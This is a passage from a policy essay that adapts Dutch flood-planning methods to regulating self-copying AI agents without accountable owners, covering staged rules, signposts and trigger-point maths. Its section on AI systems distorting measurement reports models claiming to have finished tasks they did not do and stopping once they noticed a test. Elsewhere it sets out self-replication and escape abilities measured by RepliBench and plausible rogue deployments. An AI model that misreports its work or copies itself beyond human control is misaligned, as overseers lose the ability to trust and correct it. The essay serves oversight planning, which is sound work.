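As its indicator for this, the government chooses the share of computing capacity run by self-copying AI agents with no accountable owner. A self-copying agent can start copies of itself without a person approving each one. It has an accountable owner if a registered person or company is responsible for what it does and can switch it off. A firm's own agents do not count towards the share, however many copies they make. An agent does count if it runs on stolen capacity, or if it keeps paying its cloud bills after the firm behind it has gone bankrupt. The government measures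 capacity rather than the number of agents because ten agents that fill a data centre matter more than a thousand idle ones.

The assumed tipping point is 20%. The reasoning is that beyond some share, too many ordinary services would rely on these agents for any government to switch them off. There is no evidence that this happens at 20%, and the true figure could be 5% or 50%.

The plan has three stages, each of which starts at a trigger point and lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

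- Stage A begins at once. Owners must enter every self-copying agent in a registry, cloud companies report how much capacity they cannot trace to a registered owner, and regulators get a legal power to order a shutdown.
- Stage B adds licences and resource caps. An agent needs a licence to copy itself, and the licence limits the computing capacity that the agent and all its copies may use between them.
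- Stage C is an emergency measure. Cloud companies suspend all unlicensed copying and reclaim the capacity that agents without owners are using.

To estimate how long each stage would be enough, suppose these agents now run 0.1% of computing capacity and the odds of their share grow at the rate s, as in the delivery industry. Stage A mostly gathers information, so assume it leaves s unchanged. Assume stage B lowers s by 0.4 and stage C by 1.5. The table shows how long the share would take to reach 20% if the government applied each stage from the start.

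| | Slow future (s = 0.1) | Middle future (s = 0.5) | Fast future (s = 1) | Very fast future (s = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage A | 55 years | 11 years | 5.5 years | 2.2 years |
| Stage B | Never | 55 years | 9 years | 2.6 years |
| Stage C | Never | Never | Never | 5.5 years |

As with dikes, the same tipping point can arrive at very different dates. It is 20% in every column, but under stage A the date ranges from two years away to more than half a century away.

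Stage C holds in more futures than any other stage, but if the government started there, in the slow future it would suspend useful software half a century before it had to. Starting with Stage B is easier to defend, but the licensing office would have to write caps without knowing how much capacity any agent uses. Stage A is cheap, and the other stages depend on it, because nobody can license agents they have not listed or reclaim capacity they cannot trace. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating very powerful AI, makes the general case for starting with Stage A, arguing that the capacity to govern takes so long to build that waiting for the uncertainty to clear may leave too little time.

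Like small-scale dredging, Stage A is cheap and leaves every other action available. But dredging alone keeps the river open for seventy years, whereas a registry alone doesn't slow the agents at all. A government that treated the registry as a solution would be in trouble in three of the four futures.

The government could take several routes through the stages. In the slow future it could stay with stage A for decades and then move to stage B. In the middle future the timing of that move matters a great deal. If the government moved after five years, stage B would keep the share below 20% until about year 35, but if it moved after ten, only until about year 15. Either way it would need stage C well before the end of the century. In the fast future stage B gains less than four years over stage A, so it may be better to go straight from A to C. That route works only if the government has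 prepared for it, because stage C suspends *unlicensed* copying and nobody would yet have a licence. The law could require cloud companies to treat registration as a licence until licences exist. Planners who had mapped only the route through B would probably miss the need for this small provision.

In the very fast future, no route reaches the end of the century. This never happens on the Waas, where two actions work in every future. Shaping actions that lower s beforehand, such as fixing the security holes through which agents could take over machines, help more in that future than any of the stages.

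Step five also covers preparation. While stage A is in force, the government can write the licence rules, test them with volunteers, and rehearse a suspension with the cloud companies. Haasnoot and colleagues note that a dry year makes the public more willing to accept changes to the water system, and that a plan should be ready to use such a moment. A serious incident with a runaway agent would presumably also increase public support for change, but that support might not last long enough to write the rules from scratch.

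### Routes for loosening

A staged plan also needs ways to move to lighter rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* recommends building revision and rollback into AI rules from the start, so that officials need not treat every change as exceptional and politically damaging. In the sample plan, the government could return from C to B once it had reclaimed the capacity, and from B to A if the pressure turned out to be weak.

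Favourable developments would allow the government to loosen some rules. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel describe opportunity tipping points, at which an action becomes feasible or attractive, for instance because its cost has fallen or a pilot project has succeeded. If engineers developed an identity that no agent could forge or remove, and an off switch that worked wherever the agent was running, licences would add little and the government could drop them for most agents.

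*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) develops such a rule for a single organisation deciding how much authority to give AI. The rule widens the AI's authority as evidence of its quality improves, and always keeps a validated process to fall back on. A change in confidence without better evidence has little effect on the decision. These are sensible features for a loosening route, and the fallback is the most important. However, the tests used synthetic data, and the paper leaves strategic interaction among several AI systems to future work, so it doesn't address the competition that the sample plan is about.

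It is harder to know whether loosening is safe. Suppose the country is in the middle future, and the share has stayed below 1% through ten years of stage B. Opponents of the licences will say that the danger never came, supporters will say that the licences prevented it, and the low share is consistent with both. The government could lift the licences in one region or industry and compare the share there with the share elsewhere. If it grew no faster over two or three years, the government could lift the licences more widely. In the fast future even this trial would be risky, because agents that multiplied in the trial region could spread beyond it.

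### Moves that close off other moves

People sometimes block a route without deciding to. One way to protect the Waas region from floods is to dig side channels that give the river more room, but this needs empty land. If towns spread over the land first, the option is gone. Haasnoot and colleagues' 2012 study therefore suggests widening the river first or at least reserving the space. In the real Rhine delta, the 2013 paper proposes planning rules that would keep it possible to raise the level of the IJsselmeer, the country's main freshwater lake.

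In the sample plan, the equivalent of empty land is the ability to trace what is running on a machine. If companies spend twenty years building data centres without this ability, stage C will be impossible to carry out. The Dutch build for the later option whenever something needs replacing anyway. A government could likewise require new data centres to support tracing without changing the old ones.

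Moves by people outside the government belong on the map too, and some of them are the least reversible.

| Move | Can a later government undo it? | What it closes off |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the registry | Yes, by repealing the law | Little, though nobody can recall leaked records |
| Licensing agents (stage B) | Yes, but the licence-holders may resist | Competition, if a few firms get all the licences |
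| Suspending copying (stage C) | Partly: it can lift the order, but it cannot restore agents that nobody saved | Services built around those agents |
| A developer publishing a self-copying model for anyone to download | No | Any rule that relies on knowing who has the model |
| Letting the share pass 20% | No, by assumption | Stage C |
| Letting an AI enforcement system copy itself onto every network | Probably not | Replacing the enforcer |

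In the last row, an enforcement system that followed unowned agents everywhere might hold the share near zero even in the very fast future, but it would also copy itself, and nobody could remove it.

Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, examines a flood project with the same character. The scientists Groeskamp and Kjellsson have proposed two dams, one from France to England and one from Scotland to Norway, which would turn the North Sea into a lake. They estimate that doing nothing would cost five to ten times as much as protection or retreat, and the dams would protect more than 25 million people from the rising sea. The dams would also change the sea irreversibly for people who had no part in the decision. Doorn argues that justice towards later generations means preserving the resources that keep their choices open,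 and that there should be a limit to the risks we impose on them to keep ourselves safe. This does not rule out every irreversible step, since Doorn notes that some path dependencies are worse than others.

In *Lost options commitment*, the climate researchers Martínez Montero, Brede and colleagues (2024) propose a metric for how far today's policy narrows what later generations can do. They find that a moderate emissions path would commit those generations to relying heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air, reflecting sunlight away from the earth, or both. Nothing similar exists for AI, although the aim of keeping options open has support. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), advises the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence and to keep as many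 long-term options as possible. Even without a metric, planners can check which later lines on the map each step would remove, and favour the steps that remove the fewest.

### What does not carry over from rivers

Rivers suit this method because nearly everyone wants ships to get through, and planners can state the target as a percentage. Even so, Haasnoot and colleagues report that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to judge whether an action works. People also disagree about how much harm is acceptable. The 2012 study treated a flood policy on the Waas as failed once damage passed €2.5 billion. It then halved that limit for people who trust in markets and technology, and doubled it for people who put nature and equality first. Adjusting the limit for these values moved the failure dates of the flood policies more than the differences between climate scenarios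 did.

The sample plan's 20% limit is open to the same dispute. In the slow future, a limit of 5% would bring the tipping point forward from 55 years to 40, and a limit of 50% would push it back to 69. In the fast future, limits of 5%, 20% and 50% would put the tipping point 4, 5.5 and 7 years away. The choice of limit can therefore move the date by decades if the agents spread slowly and by about three years if they spread fast, though three years is a large part of a five-year warning.

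People can sometimes agree on a first step without settling their argument. For the IJsselmeer, the 2013 paper drew separate routes for people who want government to control the water, for environmentalists and for believers in the market. The routes diverged later in the century, but all three groups could accept starting with more efficient use of water. Stage A might be a similar shared first step for AI. Someone who wants agents to stay under human ownership for good, someone who thinks an agent may one day deserve to own itself, and someone who would leave it all to the market could each want to know how much capacity these agents use. The comparison is imperfect because firms may oppose a registry as the first step towards licences, which it is on this map.

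Values also change over a century. The 2012 study describes how Dutch attitudes to rivers moved from control towards protecting nature, partly because of disasters such as the 1986 fire at the Sandoz chemical works, which killed fish along the Rhine. A plan should be able to adapt to such a change. But AI systems, unlike rivers, can influence what people think of them, and by 2080 they may have strongly shaped the opinions of the voters who review the plan. Assadi's second route to an evolutionary future involves this kind of change, with competition altering what people value before they get to choose.

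If a legislature decided that an agent could be its own accountable owner, the measured share of agents without one would immediately drop to zero, even if the agents themselves had not changed. That might be a wise decision about the rights of AI systems, or it might end the plan. Planners could at least make the procedure for redefining "owner" harder than the one for moving between stages.

No one has a tested model of how AI agents spread. The Waas model is based on validated models of a similar river, and its developers still say that a real case would need further validation. For the real delta, they had no model that was fast enough, so they relied on expert judgement and earlier studies. They estimated that the current policy would last about 30 years, but newer model results suggested about 50 years for the intended target. The delta is one of the most closely studied water systems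 in the world, whereas no studies support the sample plan's figures for the effect of stages B and C.

A poor model can still help planners find weaknesses in a plan. In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) compare the pathways method with robust decision-making, in which analysts run a plan through many simulated cases and use a statistical search to find the combinations of circumstances in which it does badly. Planners can use the resulting list of conditions without trusting any date. The paper concludes that the two methods complement each other. It also passes on the rule that planners should deal with an uncertain factor through a fixed measure now if it appears in every kind of failure, but monitor it and adapt if it appears in only some. In the sample plan, stages B and C would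 fail at any growth rate if regulators could not trace owners, so tracing belongs in stage A. Caps matter only at some growth rates, so they can wait for a signal.

Pathways also depend on different actors, a problem to which Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel admit that designers have paid little attention. On the Waas, using small ships depends on shipping companies. The sample plan depends on others at every stage. The legislature writes the rules, cloud companies measure and reclaim capacity, and other states decide what happens on their own territory. Suppose countries with 70% of the world's computing capacity adopt the plan and hold the share controlled by agents without owners at zero. If such agents take over two-thirds of the capacity in the remaining countries, they will control 20% of the world's total, even though every participating country kept to the plan.

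Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel say their method is particularly useful where planners can see trends coming and can implement actions quickly relative to the rate of change. Sea level usually meets both conditions. Kolt and colleagues, who recommend borrowing adaptive management from climate policy, warn that an AI system's behaviour may change abruptly and that the change may spread quickly to connected systems. In the fast future, stage A lasts five and a half years. The signed identities its registry relies on would take four years to introduce, leaving the government a year and a half of reliable figures before the tipping point. In the very fast future, the agents would pass 20% before the registry opened.

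## Choosing what to monitor

The sample plan has a single signpost, the share of computing capacity run by agents without owners. A rise in that share would be hard to dismiss because it is what the government wants to prevent, but the share rises only once the agents are spreading. Planners need signposts that change earlier, and need to find out which ones work before relying on them.

### Early signals and convincing ones

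Dutch water planners have had to choose signposts for changes that take decades to show. They work for the Delta Programme, the national effort to protect the Netherlands from floods and water shortages. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, use the programme as their example and judge a signpost by five criteria:

- People can measure it and can tell when it reaches its trigger point.
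- It gives a signal early enough for them to prepare and carry out the next action.
- It is reliable, so it rarely raises a false alarm or misses a real change.
- It convinces the people who would have to act, because it fits what else they know and comes from a source they trust.
- It connects to an institution that can act on it.

These criteria often conflict. Some signposts, such as global sea level, measure driving forces. Others, such as flood damage, measure performance, meaning how well the plan still meets its objective. Driving forces change first and few other things affect them, so a trend stands out sooner. Flood damage also depends on where people have built houses and how many storms happened to hit that decade. But ministers have to answer for flood damage, so it persuades them more than sea level data does.

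In the Delta Programme, a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy watches for change and warns when the plan may need its next action or a revision. A separate group checks whether the agreed measures are in place and working.

The group's list often pairs a convincing signpost with an earlier one. How often the storm surge barriers protecting the Rotterdam area close is a direct sign of whether the sea is rising beyond what the defences can handle, but they seldom close, so a trend would take years to show. The alarm that warns operators of a possible closure goes off more often, and the group expects a count of alarms to give an earlier signal. The group also tracks global sea level alongside projections for the Dutch coast, because the global figure has less noise. One of the more unusual signposts is the number of sprinklers farmers install, which shows how seriously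 they take drought.

The list gives a reason for each signpost and usually names who should monitor it, as reviewers asked. The planners also separated the indicators everyone needs to know from those that only help analysts interpret them.

The planners tested some signposts on artificial weather records. In a scenario with 4 °C of warming by 2100, half of the records showed a statistically significant trend in summer rainfall shortages at some point between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in average river flow in summer took about ten years longer to appear. A weaker trend can still justify cheap steps such as further research. The group's early warning about faster sea-level rise has so far led to research but no change in construction.

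Some of the people involved did not see why they needed this, since the programme already used scenarios and reviewed its plan every six years. A review every six years is frequent enough for sea-level rise, but in the fast future of the sample plan, the first review would come half a year after the tipping point.

### What the Niger floods show

A signpost can be easy to measure and still have little to do with the danger. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, therefore separate two qualities:

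informativeness = relevance × observability.

Relevance is how closely the true value of the signpost follows the uncertainty that matters. Observability is how well the available data reveal that true value, and both systematic error and noise reduce it. Because the formula multiplies the two, a signpost is useless if it is irrelevant or cannot be measured, however well it does on the other factor.

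Their test case is Niamey, the capital of Niger, whose levees could hold back a flow of 2,000 cubic metres a second. They imagined a flood plan that began in 1985 and tested it on real river records up to 2013. Under the plan, the city accepts a risk of one flood in 25 years and builds higher levees if the risk rises above that. They compared two signposts, the average of the yearly peak flows over the past 15 years and the highest peak of the past 25 years.

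In their model, the yearly peaks have a typical size μ and a spread σ. The average peak is about μ + 0.58σ, and the flood expected once in 25 years is about μ + 3.2σ. If the river becomes more erratic and σ rises by 100 cubic metres a second, the 25-year flood grows by 320 but the average by only 58, so a planner who watched only the average could miss most of the change. The highest peak also responds to both μ and σ, but it is much noisier because it depends on a single extreme year.

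In the real records, the average began to climb in 1997 and passed the highest of its possible trigger values in 2012. The highest peak stayed below all of its trigger values until 2010 and had clearly passed them by 2012. Raso and colleagues suggest using the average as an early warning and the highest peak as confirmation. Even together, the two left some doubt about whether the city needed new levees.

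Planners also judge a set of signposts as a whole. It should be complete, covering every uncertainty that could make the plan fail, and parsimonious, with no more signposts than it needs. One signpost can cover several dangers. If heavier rain and newly paved land would both call for higher levees, planners can measure the river. They need to tell the two causes apart only if the causes call for different actions. Extra signposts can mislead, because two that depend on the same thing will agree and falsely seem to confirm each other.

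AI planners cannot copy the Niger method directly because they do not have 15 years over which to average out the noise, but they could average across places instead. The Delta Programme already does some of this by looking at flows in ten rivers in north-western Europe, because a trend shows up sooner in several rivers than in one. A plan for AI could compare dozens of industries or countries in the same year.

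### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

The ability of AI systems to copy themselves is a driving force that researchers have tested more carefully than most of the alternatives. *RepliBench*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, breaks the task of spreading across the internet into four abilities. A system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), install itself on new machines, acquire money or computing power, and keep running without people regaining control.

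The test has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, a model must open an account with a cloud company. In another, it must forge a selfie and a matching identity card to pass a bank-style identity check. The hardest kind requires a model to make a copy of itself that can make another copy. The testers ran everything in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

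Given ten attempts, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine on their hardest versions. This measure is generous, since a model that succeeds once in every 15 attempts would almost reach it, but it makes sense here because an escaped agent could keep trying. Models were good at renting computers and moving cryptocurrency. They failed every identity check and struggled to set up copies that would keep running.

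AISI designed RepliBench to identify models that probably cannot spread by themselves because they cannot do all of its tasks. AISI does not claim that a model that passes every task can spread, because it might still fail to combine them. RepliBench is therefore a useful signpost while models are failing, but it becomes less useful as they improve. Once models pass every task, planners can no longer use it as evidence that they cannot spread, and the results don't show whether any agent is actually spreading.

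The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report later described fast increases in self-replication skills, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Public scores have not kept up. The *RepliBench* page on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous abilities, gives 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, as the latest result and notes 13 months without an update. Meanwhile, in the 2026 experiment that Müller and colleagues cite, systems copied themselves onto new machines through security holes. A government that relied on the public scores would be about a year behind the laboratories.

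### How fast AI speeds up AI research

Faster research shortens the time between generations of models and can increase the lead of whichever company has the best AI. It therefore affects both selection and whether the assumption that early expansion gives no permanent advantage holds. The most detailed measurement of research speed is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited it to examine internal data.

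Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR's researchers saw data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. Their main measure compared how fast Anthropic's index of benchmark scores rose before and after October 2025. It rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

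METR's overall judgement was slightly more cautious. It estimated that the pace on well-specified tasks was about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, the company would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

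How a government could slow the acceleration depends on what caused it. If the cause were growing computing power, limiting access to chips could work. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a government would probably have to limit how companies use AI in their research.

Other ways of measuring the same effect give very different results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both numbers could be right, because if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only about twice as fast. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little thought. It had already criticised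 a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions (METR, 2026).

Code output can be measured without asking people for their opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase means coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

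Experiments that measure how much AI speeds up developers have become harder to run. In early 2025, METR found that tasks took developers 19% longer when they used AI. When METR (2026) tried again with newer tools, it paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time those who ran several AI agents at once. METR believes AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but regards its new data as very weak evidence of how much.

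Benchmark scores therefore seem to be the best of these signposts, but they cover tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress on other tasks. METR also notes that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

METR's reading shows how much timeliness depends on access. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Outsiders could not have seen those models improving. Even the people closest to the data can be late, since the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI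 systems build better successors.)

METR's figure is weakest on institutional connection. METR cannot order anyone to act, it entered the company by invitation, and no public authority had agreed beforehand what it would do if the answer was "twice as fast".

### Signposts with little data

Planners know much less about the other candidates. The sample plan's own signpost is agents without an accountable owner, and the nearest evidence comes from METR's study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. That is an expert judgement about what could happen, not a count of agents, and nobody seems to publish such a count for any country.

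On the resources AI systems hold, RepliBench shows only that models could rent computers and sometimes persuade simulated people to give them money. Nobody knows how much money or computing power agents control in the real world. METR saw how much Anthropic spent on running its agents over time. That data would be a start, but the public did not see it.

There seems to be no published measure of how strongly traits pass from one generation of models to the next. Animal breeders have long measured inheritance by plotting the offspring's trait against the parents' and taking the slope. With a slope of 0.8, a model that flatters users more than its rivals do would pass on 80% of the difference to its successor, and about a third would remain after five generations. With a slope of 0.3, almost none would remain. Testers could do the same with models if developers recorded which earlier systems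 each one came from, as Rana and Singh propose. But a company may produce only a few major models a year, and a company that trains each new model on the outputs of the last will have a high slope for reasons unrelated to competition.

The last candidate, the divergence between what spreads and what people endorse, comes closest to the definition of long-run selection risk. In the delivery industry, an investigator could ask managers whether they would keep a dispatcher if all their competitors had to keep one too. If 82% of firms had no dispatcher and only 20% of managers preferred that, the gap would be 62 percentage points. The question should include the condition about competitors because a manager asked only about their own firm will say that it cannot afford a dispatcher.

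No one compiles such an index, but AI developers in 2026 showed what looks like the kind of gap planners would want to measure, with companies moving faster than several of their leaders said they wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. METR was then measuring a pace at Anthropic about twice the earlier one. The example has limits, because most of the acceleration came before the call, and executives may support a slowdown that they don't expect to happen. Others, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, openly disagreed.

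| Candidate signpost | Type | Best reading from 2025 or 2026 | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of AI systems to copy themselves | Driving force | Best model had better than even odds within ten attempts in 15 of 20 task families (AISI, 2025) | Does not show whether agents are spreading; public scores are out of date |
| Speed of AI-driven AI research | Driving force | 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic, interval 1.5 to 2.8 (METR, 2026) | One company; easily checked tasks; most of the best evidence is secret |
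| Inheritance of traits between model generations | Driving force | No published figure | Few generations; developers keep the records |
| Resources held by AI systems | Between the two | Models could rent computers but failed identity checks (AISI, 2025) | Measures skill in a simulation, and no actual holdings |
| Agents without an accountable owner | Performance | Small rogue deployments plausible inside four companies (METR, 2026) | Expert judgement; no count of real agents |
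| Divergence between what spreads and what people endorse | Performance | No index; several AI companies backed a slowdown in 2026 as progress sped up | Stated preferences may be insincere, and they change |

The signposts that could signal change earliest have the best data, while those closest to what people care about, at the bottom of the table, have almost none. This suggests that a government should spend money early on the signposts at the bottom. Surveys of what people endorse are cheap, and starting them early matters because a series that begins in 2040 cannot show what people wanted in 2027.

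### Changes that no single indicator shows

Most of these candidates would miss the delivery firms. The firms imitated each other's settings, but no agent copied itself or lacked an owner, and nobody used AI for research. When selection works through markets and culture, it leaves traces in many places, and each has an innocent explanation. Cheaper deliveries look like progress in the statistics, and a school that replaces class discussion with an AI tutor has probably done it to save money.

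No one can observe flood risk directly, so Dutch planners combine several indicators. A government could do the same for AI by asking firms in fifty industries each year what share of automated decisions a person still checks. A small decline in one industry could be noise, but declines in forty would be unlikely to happen by chance if the industries' shares varied independently.

Signposts may be correlated, and Haasnoot and colleagues warn that planners who don't correct for this will be overconfident. For example, a recession could make firms everywhere cut staff, and if one software company supplies fifty industries, a single update could remove the checks in all of them. Investigators would need to compare firms that use different suppliers before attributing the changes to competition.

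Some changes are dangerous only in combination. A decline in human checks matters less while firms still employ people who could bring them back, and a shortage of trained staff matters less while the checks continue. If checks and trained staff decline together, the government is losing its ability to reverse course. Raso and colleagues advise planners to analyse such signposts jointly, and give the example of heavier rain and paved land, which threaten a city only together.

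A fixed list of signposts will still omit things that nobody thought of. Haasnoot and colleagues compare a plan's signposts to binoculars trained on one object, and recommend also using a radar that sweeps the whole horizon. For AI, the radar might be a small group with no assigned indicators that collects surprising reports from teachers, nurses and trade unions, and can add signposts to the list. The group would produce many false leads, but its job would be to propose questions, and it would not need the power to trigger rules.

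Culture also makes the divergence signpost hard to interpret, because people get used to what they have. If managers who grew up without dispatchers see no need for them, the gap between practice and preference will close without any change in the industry. People might have learned that the new way is better, or this might be Assadi's second route to an evolutionary future. Asking the same question in the same words every few years would at least show when the preference changed. Comparing places that adopted the practice early with those that adopted it late would show whether opinion followed practice.

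### When those measured distort the measurement

Dewar and colleagues warned in 1993 that people may distort a signpost that measures them. Unlike a river, companies and AI systems can do the same.

Companies distort readings mostly through what they choose to publish. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be above it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. Anthropic's statement was defensible, since the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But if the trigger point were two, a regulator would act differently on "not yet two" than on "roughly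 two".

Anthropic also removed from the public assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing how the speed-up works could increase it. But outsiders must now take METR's word for much of the conclusion, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A public regulator with a legal right to see the evidence in confidence would reduce this conflict between secrecy and outside checking, though voters would then have to trust the regulator.

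Staff can also distort a reading without meaning to. Those who enjoy working with a new tool may overestimate how much it helps, and those who know that a high answer would trigger new rules have a reason to give a low one.

AI systems can also make tests unreliable. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks without doing anything, leave out parts that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. These behaviours make a model look less capable than it is. Without having to decide whether a model is deceiving them, testers can read the records of what it did, repeat tests in different settings, and treat a low score as a lower bound on its ability.

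Missed detections can distort a trend more than they distort a single reading. Regulators measure the true share of ownerless agents multiplied by the fraction that their detectors find. If each year the true share grows by half and the fraction detected falls by a third, the measured share stays the same, even though the true share is about five times as large after four years.

Regulators can check their detectors by planting harmless test agents and counting how many the detectors find. If the detectors find 60 out of 100 planted agents and report an ownerless share of 3%, the true share is probably closer to 5%. Regulators should repeat the test every year, using agents designed by people who did not build the detectors, and publish the detection rate next to the reported share. The correction works only if the planted agents are about as hard to find as the real ones. Real agents that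 have survived several sweeps will probably be harder to find, so the corrected figure is still likely to be too low.

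## Setting trigger points early enough

When regulators have a signpost they trust and have corrected it for the agents their detectors miss, they have to choose the reading at which they will act. They choose it by working backwards from the tipping point.

In the sample plan, the tipping point is a 20% share for agents without owners. Stage B, the licences and resource caps, might have a lead time of six years: one to confirm that the share is really rising, two to pass the law and three to build the licensing system. If regulators expect the share to reach 20% in 2050, they must start building the system by 2047, which is the decision node, and they need the signal by 2044. The trigger point is the share they expect to see in 2044.

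An action's lead time also depends on what is already in place. Haasnoot and colleagues note that a new measure can sometimes build on the old one, but sometimes has to wait until the old one is removed. Stage C, the suspension of unlicensed copying, would take less time to introduce after stage B than straight after stage A, because cloud companies could already tell which agents had licences.

Officials can badly misjudge lead times even for familiar engineering. London needs an upgraded or new Thames Barrier in operation by 2070, and the 2012 Thames plan allowed until 2050 to choose one. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moves that deadline to 2040, citing the time needed for planning and approval rather than faster sea-level rise. The agency had allowed five years to plan higher defences downstream of the barrier and now allows ten to fifteen.

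### When the method works

According to its developers, dynamic adaptive policy pathways suits decisions where the uncertainty is large enough to affect what planners do today and where they have several flexible actions they can take in stages. It helps most when actions stop being adequate before the planning period ends and when early choices limit later ones. A century-long plan for AI easily meets these conditions. The method also depends on planners being able to act quickly relative to the change and see trends coming, which is usually possible with sea level but harder with AI.

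Both depend on the growth advantage s, which here is the yearly growth rate of the ownerless agents' computing capacity minus the rate for everyone else's. As with the delivery firms, the odds of the ownerless share x grow by a factor of e^(st) in t years. The natural logarithm of the odds, which statisticians call the logit, turns this curve into a straight line:

logit(x) = logit(x₀) + st,

where x₀ is the share at the start. Every year adds s to the logit. The warning time T, which runs from the trigger point to the tipping point, is the distance between the two on this scale divided by the speed:

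T = [logit(tipping share) − logit(trigger share)] / s.

Epidemiologists use the same formula for new strains of a virus. *Selection for infectivity profiles in slow and fast epidemics* defines the growth advantage as the new variant's growth rate minus that of the older strains. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang*, a paper on tools for tracking the coronavirus, gives the example of a variant with an advantage of 0.1 a day, which goes from 10% to 90% of cases in 44 days. That is an s of 36.5 a year, far above anything in the sample plan, and it shows how fast things that copy themselves can spread.

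### The trigger that a lead time needs

A trigger point of 1% has a logit of −4.60, and 20% has a logit of −1.39. The distance between them is 3.21, so regulators have 3.21/s years of warning. That is 32 years if s is 0.1, 6.4 years if s is 0.5, 1.6 years if s is 2, and about four months if s is 10.

Regulators can also turn the formula round and ask which trigger gives them the time they need. If L is the lead time,

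trigger odds = tipping odds × e^(−sL).

A 20% share corresponds to odds of 0.25. If s is 0.5 per year and the lead time is six years, the odds at the trigger point are 0.25 × e^(−3), or 0.0124, which is a share of about 1.2%.

| Growth advantage s | Time for the odds to double | Warning time from a 1% trigger | Trigger for a six-year lead time | Trigger for a six-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
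| 0.1 | 7 years | 32 years | 12% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 6.4 years | 1.2% | 16% |
| 2 | 4 months | 1.6 years | 1.5 parts per million | 8% |
| 10 | 25 days | 4 months | Far less than one chip | 0.17% |

No single trigger point in the fourth column suits every value of s. If regulators choose 12% and s turns out to be 0.5, the licences arrive almost five years late, when ownerless agents run 73% of computing capacity. If they choose 1.2% and s turns out to be 0.1, the licences arrive 24 years early.

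When s is 2, the six-year trigger is a share of 1.5 parts per million, which is probably too small to measure. *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a variant. That number is 149 for a variant at 2% and, by the same formula, about two million for a share of 1.5 parts per million. If the audit wrongly flags one honest server in 10,000, those two million samples would contain about 200 false hits and three real ones. The sample plan also assumes that ownerless agents already hold 0.1% of capacity. If s were 2, their share would have passed the six-year trigger more than three years ago.

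A 1% trigger is more realistic and has a precedent. During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted to catch new coronavirus lineages at or below 1% of local cases, and aimed to sequence at least 5% of confirmed infections. *Geospatial and demographic patterns of SARS-CoV-2 spread in Massachusetts* describes how the target became hard to interpret once most people tested themselves at home and fewer results reached laboratories. An AI registry could become hard to interpret in the same way if agents moved from large cloud companies to private machines.

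The two difficult conditions fit into one line. If x_min is the smallest share that regulators can measure reliably, a trigger can work only if

s × L ≤ logit(tipping share) − logit(x_min).

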